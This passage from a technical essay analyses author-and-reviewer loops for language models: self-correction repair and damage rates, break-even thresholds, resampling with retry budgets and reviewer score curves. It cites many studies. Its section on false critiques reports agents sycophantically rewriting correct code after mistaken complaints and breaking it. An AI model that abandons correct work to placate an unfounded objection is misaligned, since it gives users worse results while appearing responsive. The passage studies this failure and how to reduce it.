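GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have the same break-even belief on GSM8K, 0.88, but revision helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose accuracy started below that, and hurt GPT-4 Turbo, whose accuracy started above it. The last column must agree with the change in accuracy, because accuracy after revision is a weighted average of the two rates. But the comparison does show that a model can repair wrong answers at seven times the rate it damages correct ones and still lose accuracy by revising everything.

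Changing the prompt moved both rates in the same direction. Averaged over the three tasks, a prompt telling Llama 3 8B to look for errors raised α from 0.29 to 0.49 and β from 0.09 to 0.32. A prompt stressing confidence lowered them to 0.15 and 0.04. If those averages held for every draft, the error-finding prompt would gain more than asking again when the belief that the draft is correct is below about 0.46, and less above it. An orchestrator could therefore use the error-finding prompt only when the draft is probably defective. Yang and colleagues improved both rates by fine-tuning models on a mix of examples, some beginning with correct answers and others with incorrect ones.

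A follow-up, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), predicted accuracy over five rounds from rates measured in one, and the observed accuracy stayed close to the prediction. Averages over a whole test set can therefore be fairly stable. The theory also gives each question its own pair of rates, which matters to an orchestrator because reviewers don't refuse drafts at random. Among refused drafts, α will be higher than average if the reviewer mostly catches blatant errors that the author can easily fix, and lower if it mostly refuses work on problems that the author cannot solve.

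The answer format also affects how often self-correction turns correct answers into wrong ones. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, most of them small, on the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, with up to five rounds of self-correction. The models seldom changed their multiple-choice answers, so they kept correct answers but rarely fixed wrong ones. They changed open-ended answers often. Many early changes fixed errors, but changes from correct to wrong became more common in later rounds.

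Two authors with the same ratio of repair to damage (α/β) can need different thresholds if rounds have a cost. With *c*/*L* = 0.02, the break-even belief is 0.81 for an author with α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, but 0.50 for one with α = 0.05 and β = 0.01. The second author so rarely changes the work that most rounds are wasted. Multiple-choice self-correction resembles this second case.

### The case against self-correction, then and now

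Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying often made their answers worse. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruct-of-Reflection*, tested GPT-3.5 on two sets of school mathematics problems and found that changes from correct to wrong were often at least as common as corrections. Accuracy fell by up to 3 percentage points. Feedback from tools such as a code interpreter reduced the losses but did not reliably prevent them.

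Liu and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies reported steady gains. Those studies used the answer key to decide which answers to revise, so correct answers never went back to the author. That procedure measures α and sets β to zero. An orchestrator with a real reviewer cannot do this because it would need *r* = 0.

Those results come from GPT-3.5 and are no longer a good guide to what revision does to code. In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several revision methods on 182 programming problems, with GPT-5.2 writing the code. GPT-5.2 solved 62.7% of the problems at its first attempt and 69.9% after revision by TextGrad, a method in which a language model supplies the feedback. The success rate rose even though TextGrad objected to already correct code on an average of 113 problems, when only about 114 first attempts were correct. On the easy problems, 99.6% of first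 attempts and 98.2% of final versions were correct, so almost all of the correct code stayed correct.

Another method, ConTested, flagged correct code as wrong on about 105 problems, nearly as many as TextGrad, but its final accuracy was lower than that of the unrevised code. The number of false alarms is therefore not enough to estimate the damage they do. Dong and colleagues' own method cut the number of problems with false alarms to 14. It has the model write ten slow but simple programs for each problem, runs them on hundreds of random inputs, and estimates from their patterns of agreement which one is reliable. It then builds tests from that program, or uses only the public tests if no program seems reliable enough. Its final accuracy was 72.8%, or about five more problems solved than with TextGrad, even though 99 fewer problems had false alarms. This again suggests that most false alarms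 wasted a round but did no other harm.

The damage rate β can still be very high. Wu and colleagues report measured values close to 0.94. At that rate, with *c*/*L* = 0.02, the break-even belief would be only 0.51 even if the author repaired every defective draft.

### What a false critique does to correct work

The break-even formula's weakest assumption is that β is the same whatever the reviewer has said. When a reviewer rejects a correct draft, all its objections to the draft's substance are false, so the relevant β is the rate at which an author damages a correct draft after reading a false critique. Yang and colleagues only asked a model to look at its answer again, which is a milder test.

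Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested the harsher case by giving agents deliberately mistaken complaints. One agent had written code that passed all 153 of its tests. After a complaint that named no failing case, it rewrote the code, and the new version failed three of the tests. Bui calls this a false reversal and measured how often it happened with five Gemini models, from the small 3.5 Flash-Lite to the new 4.0 Argon.

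| Task | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash | 4.0 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch review, SWE-Together | 28% | 23% | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| Patch review, SWE-Interact | 9% | 15% | 13% | 7% | 10% |
| Answers to Humanity's Last Exam | 70% | 66% | 35% | 20% | 8% |
| Professional reports | 93% | 100% | 53% | 27% | 0% |

Newer and larger models mostly resist false complaints better, but the rate depends at least as much on the task. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions, where an author has little to check its answer against. With the other running values unchanged, raising β from 0.08 to 0.70 lowers the break-even belief from 0.85 to 0.45. The report figures come from only 20 scenarios, so a single reversal moves them by about 7 points.

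These figures may not carry over directly to a coding loop. In the patch-review tests, the agent assesses a patch before someone challenges it, so a reversal may change its judgement without breaking any code. In Bui's longer coding sessions, a simulated user makes the complaints, and the mistaken ones name no failing case. But a reviewer model usually gives reasons, which may make a false objection more persuasive, or easier to check and dismiss.

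The repair rate also depends on the critique. Suppose an author fixes 60% of defects when the reviewer names the real fault and 20% when it names a wrong one. With Mahmud's reviewers, whose explanations were right for 94% of the defects they caught, α would be 0.58 and the break-even belief 0.82. If only half of the explanations were right, α would be 0.40 and the break-even belief 0.76. A reviewer that correctly refuses work but names the wrong fault therefore lowers the threshold, even if *f* and *r* stay the same.

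When a reviewer accepts a draft, it usually raises no objections, so a revision would have no specific fault to fix. This changes the advice for weak authors. At the standard rates, the 50% author should revise even accepted drafts, because a belief of 0.73 is below the break-even belief of 0.83. The rates that Yang and colleagues measured for asking Llama 3 8B again, without objections, fit this case better. They put the break-even belief at 0.71, so the accepted draft should ship.

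### Critique uptake

A critique can help or harm only if the author acts on it. Let *u* be the share of critiques that the author acts on, and suppose for now that it acts on valid and spurious ones equally often. Repair and damage both shrink in proportion to *u*. If α and β now stand for the rates when the author does act, the break-even belief becomes

(α − *c*/(*uL*)) / (α + β).

If the author acts on only one critique in three, the effective cost of each round triples, which lowers the acceptance threshold from 0.83 to 0.77. If it acts on fewer than about one in thirty, no draft is worth sending back.

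*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a better reviewer can be less useful for this reason. It compared two systems built from the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one, a planner divides up the problem, an executor writes the answer and a reviewer criticises it. In the other, three equal agents discuss a shared answer and must all approve it before submission.

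| | Planner, executor and reviewer | Three equal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of warnings that point to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Useful critiques followed by a changed answer | 34% | 94% |
| Repair rate guided by the reviewer | 5% | 29% |

The system with the more precise reviewer solved fewer of the hard problems. Its repair rate was 0.05. If α in the running example were that low, with β at 0.1, the break-even belief would be 0.21, and the orchestrator should ship the 70% author's refused drafts, since its belief in them is 0.40. An author that ignores most critiques would presumably do less damage too, but even if β were a third as large, the break-even belief would be 0.37, still below 0.40.

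Uptake explains only part of the gap. The three agents changed their answer after a useful critique about 2.8 times as often, but their repair rate was 5.6 times as high, so their changes also seem to have been better. The two systems differ in several other ways, including who has to approve an answer, so the cause is hard to isolate. Requiring the executor to acknowledge each critique lowered final accuracy, while placing the critique directly in the executor's working context helped somewhat.

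The opposite failure is an author that obeys every critique. It makes all the suggested repairs, but also all the suggested changes that damage correct work. Telling it to stand firm reduces both, and Bui found that such prompts reduced false reversals only by making agents reject valid corrections as well. An orchestrator needs an author that acts on valid critiques and ignores spurious ones.

| Author | Valid critiques acted on | Spurious critiques acted on | α | β | Break-even belief |
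|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys everything | 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Stands firm | 30% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Discriminates | 90% | 30% | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

If the strong author is also discriminating, its refused draft is worth sending back after all, because 0.84 is below 0.91. Sending a correct draft back to such an author does almost no harm, so the orchestrator can refuse more drafts.

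Bui's method tries to produce this kind of author without retraining. Before reading any feedback, the agent writes down its main claims about the work, the checks that support each one, and its confidence in them. It then compares each complaint with this record. If the complaint is vague, the agent keeps well-supported work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent runs a check and revises only if the check finds an error. In patch review, false reversals fell to zero or nearly zero for all five models. Writing the same record after reading the complaint gave very little of the benefit.

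The share of professional reports that passed after review rose from 30% to 95% for 3.5 Flash-Lite. For 4.0 Argon, which already made no false reversals, it fell from 95% to 90%, a difference of one scenario. The method helps most when β is high.

Human authors often separate good review comments from bad ones without being told to. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) counts 114 discussions in which developers accepted review feedback from coding agents and 67 in which they dismissed it as incorrect. In one of these, an agent warned that a change had removed some required Java setup steps and would break the build. The developer replied that the steps had never existed, whereas an author model that follows every review comment might have added them.

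### Degrees of defect and further rounds

The formula treats work as either correct or defective, but a patch usually has to meet many requirements, and a revision aimed at one of them can break another. If a revision has a 0.5% chance of breaking each of 20 satisfied requirements, it has about a 10% chance of breaking at least one. The damage rate therefore tends to rise with the size of the work and with how much of it the author rewrites.

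Defects also differ in severity. If the faults that revision removes cost *L*₁ and those it introduces cost *L*₂, the break-even belief is

(α*L*₁ − *c*) / (α*L*₁ + β*L*₂).

Suppose revision fixes faults costing 100 units and introduces faults costing 20. With the other running values unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.94. Severity therefore affects the threshold even when rounds are free, but only through the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of fault. A strict threshold can be justified for a reviewer that finds security holes if the author's revisions at worst leave clumsy code, but not for one that complains about style if the revisions sometimes open security holes.

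The formula also assumes that the orchestrator ships after one revision, which is true of the last decision before a cap on rounds. For example, Honegumi RAG Assistant approves its third draft without review, so if the second draft is refused, it is revised once and then shipped. Where the loop continues, another review can catch some of the damage. But at the running example's rates, the reviewer would refuse 70% of the broken drafts and the author would repair 60% of those at the next attempt, so more than half of the damage would remain.

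### Repairing with the failed draft in view

Estimates of α can be badly wrong if they are based on how often the author solves a problem from scratch. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models hard problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with an incorrect solution, and told the models to check that solution before writing their own. Seeing the incorrect solution typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20%.

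A model's accuracy when shown a wrong draft directly measures α, though another model may have written the draft. On a hard subset of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B solved 52% of the problems from scratch but only 18% when shown one wrong draft. If β is 0.1 and *c*/*L* is 0.02, an orchestrator that used 52% for α would set its threshold at 0.81, instead of the correct 0.56 that follows from 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on the same problems (89% from scratch and 88% with the draft), but it fell by about 6 points on two other competition sets.

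Accuracy still fell on most tasks when the draft was labelled as incorrect. In an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions stayed closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch did. Some models recovered when they recognised for themselves that the draft was wrong, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. Correctly rejecting a draft therefore does not guarantee a useful revision, even if the author believes the rejection.

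Revision can nevertheless beat a set of fresh attempts. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small open models write eight solutions to each problem and revise each one four times, then took a majority vote. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0%, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less, rising from 79.0% to 81.6%. The comparison favors revision because each revised solution needed 12 more calls to the model, and the study did not test extra fresh attempts using the same amount of computation.

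The critique contributed little of this gain. When Bilal and colleagues removed it and had the model rework its solutions without one, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6%. They also found that individual revisions were noisy and sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones, which the vote across eight solutions helped to hide. A loop that revises a single draft has no such vote, so errors introduced by its revisions end up in the final output.

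## Discarding rejected work and trying afresh

If a rejected draft makes the next one worse, the orchestrator can discard it and have the author start again from the original task. This resampling loop ships the first draft the reviewer accepts. Because no draft is revised, the repair and damage rates don't affect the result. It depends on the author's accuracy *p*, the reviewer's error rates *f* and *r*, the defect loss *L*, and the round cost *c*, which now covers one fresh attempt and its review.

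### The number of attempts and the quality of the result

A draft can pass because it is correct and the reviewer recognises it, or because it is defective and the reviewer misses the defect. The chance that an attempt passes is therefore

*s* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If attempts are independent and each is accepted with probability *s*, the loop needs 1/*s* attempts on average. The acceptance precision, the share of shipped work that is correct, is *p*(1 − *r*)/*s*.

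Allowing more attempts doesn't raise this precision. Each new draft comes from the same author and goes to the same reviewer, so a draft that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be defective as one that passes on the first. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves this by taking the probability that the first accepted draft comes at a given attempt and is defective, then summing over all attempts. The total is (1 − *p*)*f*/*s*.

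A shipped draft thus costs *c*/*s* for the attempts, plus *L* times the chance that it is defective:

[*c* + (1 − *p*)*fL*] / *s*.

The table applies this to the 70% author with *L* = 100. The lenient reviewer is the one from the running example.

| | No review | Lenient (*f* = 0.30, *r* = 0.20) | Strict (*f* = 0.05, *r* = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt passes | 1 | 0.65 | 0.365 |
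| Average attempts | 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Cost if an attempt costs 2 | 32.0 | 16.9 | **9.6** |
| Cost if an attempt costs 20 | 50.0 | **44.6** | 58.9 |

The strict reviewer rejects half of all correct drafts, but it is a much better choice when attempts cost little. It costs less than the lenient reviewer when each attempt costs less than about 8. At 20 per attempt, it is worse than having no reviewer.

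The strict reviewer also has the lower discrimination, with *J* = 0.45 against 0.50. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive how far such a loop falls short of always shipping correct work, and their formula explains the apparent contradiction. In the simplest case, it implies that review raises precision above the author's own accuracy by

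*p*(1 − *p*)*J*/*s*.

The gain is proportional to *J* and inversely proportional to the share of drafts that pass. The strict reviewer's *J* is a tenth lower than the lenient reviewer's, but it passes little more than half as many drafts, so its gain is 26 points, compared with 16 for the lenient reviewer.

False rejects lower precision slightly. Raising the false-reject rate *r* from 0.20 to 0.50 while the false-accept rate *f* stays at 0.30 lowers precision from 0.86 to 0.80, because each rejected correct draft gives a defective one another chance to be accepted. The claim that false rejects in a resampling loop reduce only throughput is strictly true only if the reviewer never accepts a defective draft. A stricter threshold raises precision because it lowers *f* by a larger factor than it lowers 1 − *r*.

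The orchestrator can sometimes cut the round cost without changing precision. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* notes that when a draft has to pass several checks, running them in sequence and stopping at the first failure accepts exactly the same drafts as running them all. This reduces only the cost of checking, and a strict loop saves the most because most of its drafts fail.

### What a refusal costs when the loop starts over

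Write *K* for the expected cost of starting over, as given by the formula above. It takes the place of *h*, the charge for handing a refused draft to a person, so the acceptance threshold becomes

*b* ≥ 1 − *K*/*L*.

With the lenient reviewer and a cost of 2 per attempt, *K* is 16.9 and the threshold is 0.83. The belief that a draft is good is 0.86 after the reviewer accepts it and 0.40 after the reviewer refuses it. Only the first is above the threshold, so following the reviewer's verdict is right.

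If the reviewer returns scores, *K* and the cut-off depend on each other, so the orchestrator has to find both together by choosing the cut-off that minimizes *K*. The results below use the earlier bell-curve scores and the 70% author.

| Attempt cost and defect loss | Best cut-off | Belief required | Average attempts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 20, *L* = 100 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
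| *c* = 2, *L* = 100 | 1.52 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 0.94 |
| *c* = 2, *L* = 1,000 | 2.36 | 0.96 | 8.7 | 0.98 |

Serious defects do justify a strict threshold in the resampling loop. It reviews every new draft, so it can keep generating drafts until one looks exceptionally good. In the single-revision repair loop, making *L* ten times as large raised the threshold only from 0.83 to 0.854, because that loop shipped the revised draft whatever its quality.

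*K* is easy to underestimate in agent systems with a limited budget, where a restart can use only the remaining steps. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated how often a fresh run would succeed with the budget left at each point of a failed one. Restarting failed runs at a suitable early point would have raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, assuming that the policy never restarted a run that was going to succeed. Restarting wherever a language-model judge located a fault lowered expected success, by 0.03 with OpenAI's o3 as the judge and by 0.07 with GPT-6 Astra. The newest judges reported a fault in 8 of 10 successful runs, and restarting those runs lowered their chance of success by 0.46 on average. On failed runs, the judges often called for the restart too late or not at all. Leaving out one group of tasks reduced the losses and turned o3's into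 a gain of 0.01, but no judge came near the 0.13 that accurate restarts would have gained.

### Hard tasks and the best number of attempts

Early results on resampling looked much better than the precision formula would suggest because they measured whether any attempt was correct, not whether the selected attempt was. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy with answers picked by majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rose only from 40.5% to at most 41.4%.

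Stroebl and colleagues then showed that a loop with an imperfect reviewer can do worse as it runs longer. They used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the reviewer, and a much larger test suite as the standard of correctness. A loop scored 1 for shipping a correct program and 0 for giving up, and it lost points for shipping a program that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. When that penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models whose curves they compared, even though the score deducted nothing for the attempts themselves. In their theoretical model, with a penalty of 10, almost every author did best by making no attempts.

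This is consistent with the claim that precision stays the same from one attempt to the next, because that claim applies to a single task. A set of tasks contains easy and hard ones, and the easy ones leave the loop within a few attempts while the hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy and the author solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

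In this model, 84% of programs that pass at the first attempt are correct. A first rejection lowers the probability that the task is easy rather than hard from 0.58 to 0.17. The share of passing programs that are correct falls to 58% at the second attempt and 42% at the third, and eventually settles at 37%. If shipping a wrong program loses as much value as shipping a correct one gains, a passing program is worth shipping only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct, so the loop should stop after two attempts. If a wrong program loses twice as much, the loop should stop after one.

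How fast precision falls depends on the model producing the work. For the Code Llama models it fell gradually, and the best number of attempts was much higher when false accepts carried a low penalty. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. Their models and tasks are also old, and the tasks are easy by current standards, so the specific limits matter less than the mechanism. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirms the mechanism on mathematics problems. Human experts rechecked accepted answers and found a larger share of false accepts among problems that had needed more attempts. Language-model judges underestimated that share when they did the same check.

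Differences in task difficulty also make the simple formulas too optimistic. Suppose the 70% author is right 95% of the time on three-fifths of its tasks and 32.5% on the rest. The lenient reviewer's precision falls from 0.86 to 0.81 and the strict one's from 0.96 to 0.93, and both need more attempts. If each attempt costs 2, the strict reviewer still has the lower cost, 13.8 against 22.0. The formulas can be further off for weak authors. Iyengar reports an average success rate of 27% per attempt for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

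An orchestrator that reads scores should raise its cut-off after repeated refusals. With the bell-curve scores, *L* = 100 and *c* = 2, the best cut-off is 0.78 on the easy tasks in this mixture and 1.73 on the hard ones. The required belief that the work is correct falls from 0.96 to 0.67, because starting over on a hard task takes a lot of work and is unlikely to yield anything better. Even this lower belief requires a higher score, because the same score is weaker evidence on a hard task.

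The precision ceiling also means that a weak author cannot catch up with a strong one through more attempts if its accepted work is correct less often than the strong author's first drafts. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match a single GPT-4o attempt on HumanEval at any budget. But a stronger author improves precision less than its accuracy suggests, because its wrong programs also pass fixed tests more often.

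### Moving attempts to other tasks

Stopping work on a task early frees attempts for others. In Iyengar's simulation on competitive programming problems, stopping each task at its first accepted program used 5% to 25% less of the budget than using the task's full allowance, with about the same success. Using the saved budget on unresolved tasks raised success by 0.56 percentage points. The gain was small because no author could solve most of the problems.

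A false accept can even help the other tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed number of attempts among a set of questions. When a policy stays with one question until an answer passes, some false accepts increased the number of questions it solved correctly at intermediate budgets, because they moved it on from questions it was unlikely to solve. That count treats a wrong answer as no worse than an unanswered question. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), which studies a similar problem, separately tracks the share of questions that leave the pool with a wrong answer, and an orchestrator that pays for defects needs that figure too. The study also finds that wrong answers are longer than correct ones in every workload, and that questions with lower pass rates produce longer outputs. Since model providers usually charge by length, an attempt at a hard task costs more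 than the average *c* and is less likely to succeed.

### How the reviewer's curve limits precision

When a reviewer returns scores, the orchestrator can trade more attempts for higher precision. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any one question, the author's accuracy and the reviewer's ROC curve fully determine this trade-off. Two reviewers with the same curve therefore give the same results, whatever models or prompts they use.

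For a given author, precision depends only on (1 − *r*)/*f*, which is the slope of the line from the curve's origin to the chosen cut-off. In the running example, the slope is 2.67 at the lenient setting and 10 at the strict one.

Raising the cut-off moves the point down the curve towards the origin, where almost nothing passes and the number of attempts grows without limit. If the curve leaves the origin with slope *m*, precision approaches

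*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*).

When a reviewer scores drafts, the precision it can reach with a given author is limited by how much more common its highest scores are among correct drafts than among defective ones. If the author's drafts are correct 70% of the time, reaching 99% precision requires those scores to be at least 42 times as common among correct drafts. A reviewer can reach 100% precision in a finite number of attempts only if it gives some correct drafts a score that no defective draft ever receives.

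Results at small budgets depend on the opposite corner of the curve, where nearly every draft passes and the key factor is whether the lowest-scoring drafts are mostly defective. In the running example, discarding the drafts that the lenient reviewer rejects adds 16 points of precision for an average of 0.54 extra attempts, or 30 points per extra attempt.

The two corners can have very different shapes, so results at small budgets don't predict results at large ones. Suppose three reviewers all reach *f* = 0.30 and *r* = 0.20 at their lenient setting. They perform identically when the average number of attempts is at most 1.54.

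- The first returns only pass or fail, so its precision stays at 0.86.
- The second has a stricter setting that passes half of the correct drafts and 5% of the defective ones. Its precision reaches 0.96.
- The third has a stricter setting that passes 5% of each, perhaps because its highest scores go to confident, polished writing. With 20 attempts on average, its precision falls back to 0.70, the same as with no review.

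Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a loop with any performance at small budgets could end up with a precision of either 0 or 1. If the curve has no dents, which rules out the third reviewer, more attempts cannot lower precision. Even then, a loop that has improved so far might already be at its ceiling or might go on to reach perfect precision.

In a test of the theory on 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions, the measured accuracies closely followed the predictions. On one question, picking the highest-scoring of up to three answers gave almost the same accuracy with every reviewer, but accuracy varied by reviewer when there were more answers to pick from. The pattern held over the whole GSM8K test set. With Qwen3-1.7B as the author, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good reviewers at small budgets but differed noticeably at larger ones. A trial with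 two or three attempts per task is therefore a poor way to choose a reviewer for a loop that will run to twenty. Scoring a sample of labelled drafts is more informative because it measures the curve itself, although the sample must be large to measure the corner near the origin, where there are few drafts.

### Why a retry budget makes strictness affordable

Most loops have a limit on attempts, and a strict reviewer may refuse every draft before the loop reaches it. Iyengar's SPLIT, a method for dividing a budget between attempts and review, includes this possibility. If the loop may make *N* attempts, its chance of shipping correct work is

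[*p*(1 − *r*)/*s*] × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*].

The first factor is the acceptance precision, and the second is the chance that at least one draft passes. A stricter threshold raises the precision but lowers the chance of a pass, which extra attempts restore. The table gives the result for the 70% author.

| Attempts allowed | No filter | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **70.0%** | 56.0% | 35.0% |
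| 2 | 70.0% | **75.6%** | 57.2% |
| 4 | 70.0% | **84.9%** | 80.3% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 85.7% | **86.0%** |
| 8 | 70.0% | 86.1% | **93.4%** |

With one attempt, any filter can only reduce the number of correct drafts that get through. With two attempts, the strict reviewer rejects both drafts 40% of the time. With eight, the chance that it rejects every draft is below 3%, and its higher precision makes it the better choice.

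Iyengar found the same order in a software-engineering experiment. A 32-billion-parameter coding agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source projects. A language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct, and the loop randomly chose one of the patches that scored above a cut-off and submitted it.

With one attempt, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues without a filter but 25.1% with a cut-off of 0.5, because the filter threw away 23% of the correct patches and the agent could not try again. SPLIT chose its settings on half of the issues and applied them to the other half. It used no filter when the limit was one attempt, a lenient cut-off when it was two, and a stricter one when it was four or more. Averaged over limits from 1 to 16 attempts, its best version came within 0.33 points of the best choice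 in hindsight. Always using 0.5 fell 2.62 points short of that choice, and never filtering fell 3.58 points short.

A stricter cut-off was not always better at large budgets, however. A version of SPLIT that assumed the same reviewer error rates on every issue wrongly chose the strictest cut-off at 16 attempts and lost 2.36 points on average. The reviewer was more lenient on easy issues, so a strict cut-off left some hard issues with no accepted patch even after 16 attempts.

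In Iyengar's comparison, submitting the highest-scoring patch without a cut-off beat every cut-off from two attempts upward. At 16 attempts, it beat the best cut-off by 4.4 points. Dorner and colleagues conclude that a cut-off beats picking the best of *N*, but they compare the two methods at the same average number of attempts. A loop with a cut-off can therefore stop early when its first draft is good and use the saved attempts on later questions. Iyengar gave both methods the same limit, so stopping early had no benefit, and an issue with no accepted patch counted as a failure. Choosing the highest score also avoids the problem of issues varying in difficulty, because it compares patches only with others for the same issue.

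The model that writes the attempts sometimes limits how much selection can add. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano eight times on each SWE-bench Verified task and had language models first judge the patches and then compare the survivors. The share of tasks resolved rose from 67.0% to 76.4%, while a perfect selector would have reached 79.0%. In 89% of the remaining failures, none of the eight patches was correct, so no acceptance threshold could have helped.

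A better reviewer can raise precision without using up the retry budget. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a reviewer of code repairs. The trained reviewer rejected 87.4% of incorrect repairs, compared with 73.0% for a version trained only on examples, and it also accepted more of the correct ones. Replacing the original reviewer with the trained one, while keeping the same repair author, raised the share of problems resolved from 31.9% to 36.5%.

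### What it costs to accept nothing

Iyengar's experiment scores a missing patch the same as a wrong one, as benchmarks usually do, so filtering a single attempt could only lower the score. Many users would rather have no patch than a wrong one. If a correct patch scored +1, a wrong patch −1 and no patch 0, the 0.5 cut-off at one attempt would need to stop only 11% of the wrong patches to make up for the correct ones it rejected.

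Let *D* be the loss from ending with nothing, measured, like *L*, relative to the value of shipping correct work. On the last attempt, rejecting the draft loses *D* whatever its quality, so the acceptance threshold is 1 − *D*/*L*. With *L* = 100 and one attempt by the 70% author, the best policy is the strict reviewer if *D* is below 26, the lenient reviewer if it is between 26 and 60, and no filter if it is above 60. Being strict from the start therefore suits a loop that can hand the task to a competent person at a cost of 20, but not one that must deliver something by a deadline.

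Stroebl and colleagues' scoring fits the same formula. A correct program scores 1, giving up scores 0 and a wrong program scores −4, so *D* is 1 and *L* is 5. A passing program is therefore worth shipping only if it is correct with probability at least 0.80. If the penalty for a wrong program is 10, that threshold rises to 0.91. In their two-type model, programs that pass at the first attempt are correct 84% of the time, so a single attempt is worthwhile at a penalty of 4 but not at 10.

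If ending with nothing is as bad as shipping a defect, the orchestrator should always ship something, and it can relax its standard as the attempts run out. With three attempts and the 70% author, it could apply the strict setting to the first draft and the lenient one to the second and, if it rejects both, ship the third without review. This ships correct work 86% of the time, as often as the strict setting alone does with five attempts. SPLIT chooses one cut-off for the whole run, so it misses this gain.

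### Starting afresh or keeping the draft

After a refusal, the orchestrator may be able to either revise the draft or request a new one. In the running example, the two options are almost equally likely to produce a correct draft. A fresh draft from the 70% author is correct with probability 0.70. The refused draft is correct with probability 0.40, and revising it raises this to 0.72 if the repair rate is 0.6 and the damage rate is 0.1. If the damage rate is 0.3 instead, revision gives 0.64, so a fresh draft is the better choice.

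The 0.70 success rate for a fresh attempt holds if the rejection reveals nothing about the task. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks described above, the rate falls to 0.57 after a rejection. Revision probably succeeds less often too, since an author that can't solve a problem from scratch may be no better at repairing a solution to it. The comparison therefore needs both rates measured on tasks where work was rejected.

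*Repair or Resample?* (2026) compared three ways of retrying 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on long web tasks. It reran the tasks with no guidance, after the system had reflected on its failure, or with feedback from a critic agent. With three attempts each, reflection and critic feedback did no better than unguided reruns. Most recoveries came from chance variation between runs rather than from correcting the original fault. All three methods restarted the whole task, so the result is weak evidence about edits to a nearly finished draft.

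*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a way to reuse edits from failed runs on software tasks. When a monitor predicts failure and stops a run, the agent starts again with a clean prompt and a clean copy of the code. It can inspect, apply or remove the old edits through a tool, and the prompt describes them as an unverified lead. This worked better than a restart with nothing carried over. The agent does not have to redo sound edits, and it never sees the earlier reasoning, which could lock it into the same mistake.

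## Repairing the same work over several rounds

An orchestrator that keeps a draft can send it back more than once. The simplest loop revises every draft in every round, whatever the reviewer says. If a share *Q* of the drafts is correct before a round, the share afterwards is

*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − β) + (1 − *Q*)α.

The first term is the correct drafts that survive revision, and the second is the defective drafts that revision repairs. *Q* stops changing when it reaches α/(α + β). Revision moves the chance that a draft is correct towards this level, so this level is also the break-even belief when rounds are free.

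Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − α − β, which is 0.3 in the running example, where α = 0.6 and β = 0.1. The table shows the share of drafts that are correct after each round.

| Rounds | 30% author | 70% author | 95% author | 70% author, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 81.0% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 84.3% | 86.6% | 66.7% |
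| 3 | 84.2% | 85.3% | 86.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 85.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 66.7% |

With β at 0.1, five rounds of forced revision make the three authors nearly equal, as the weak author gains 56 points and the strong one loses 9. Yang and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2025 study of self-correction. They varied the starting accuracy, and repeated self-correction brought it to the same final value each time. When a perfect reviewer protected the correct answers, making β zero, accuracy rose to 100%.

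### Fixed numbers of rounds

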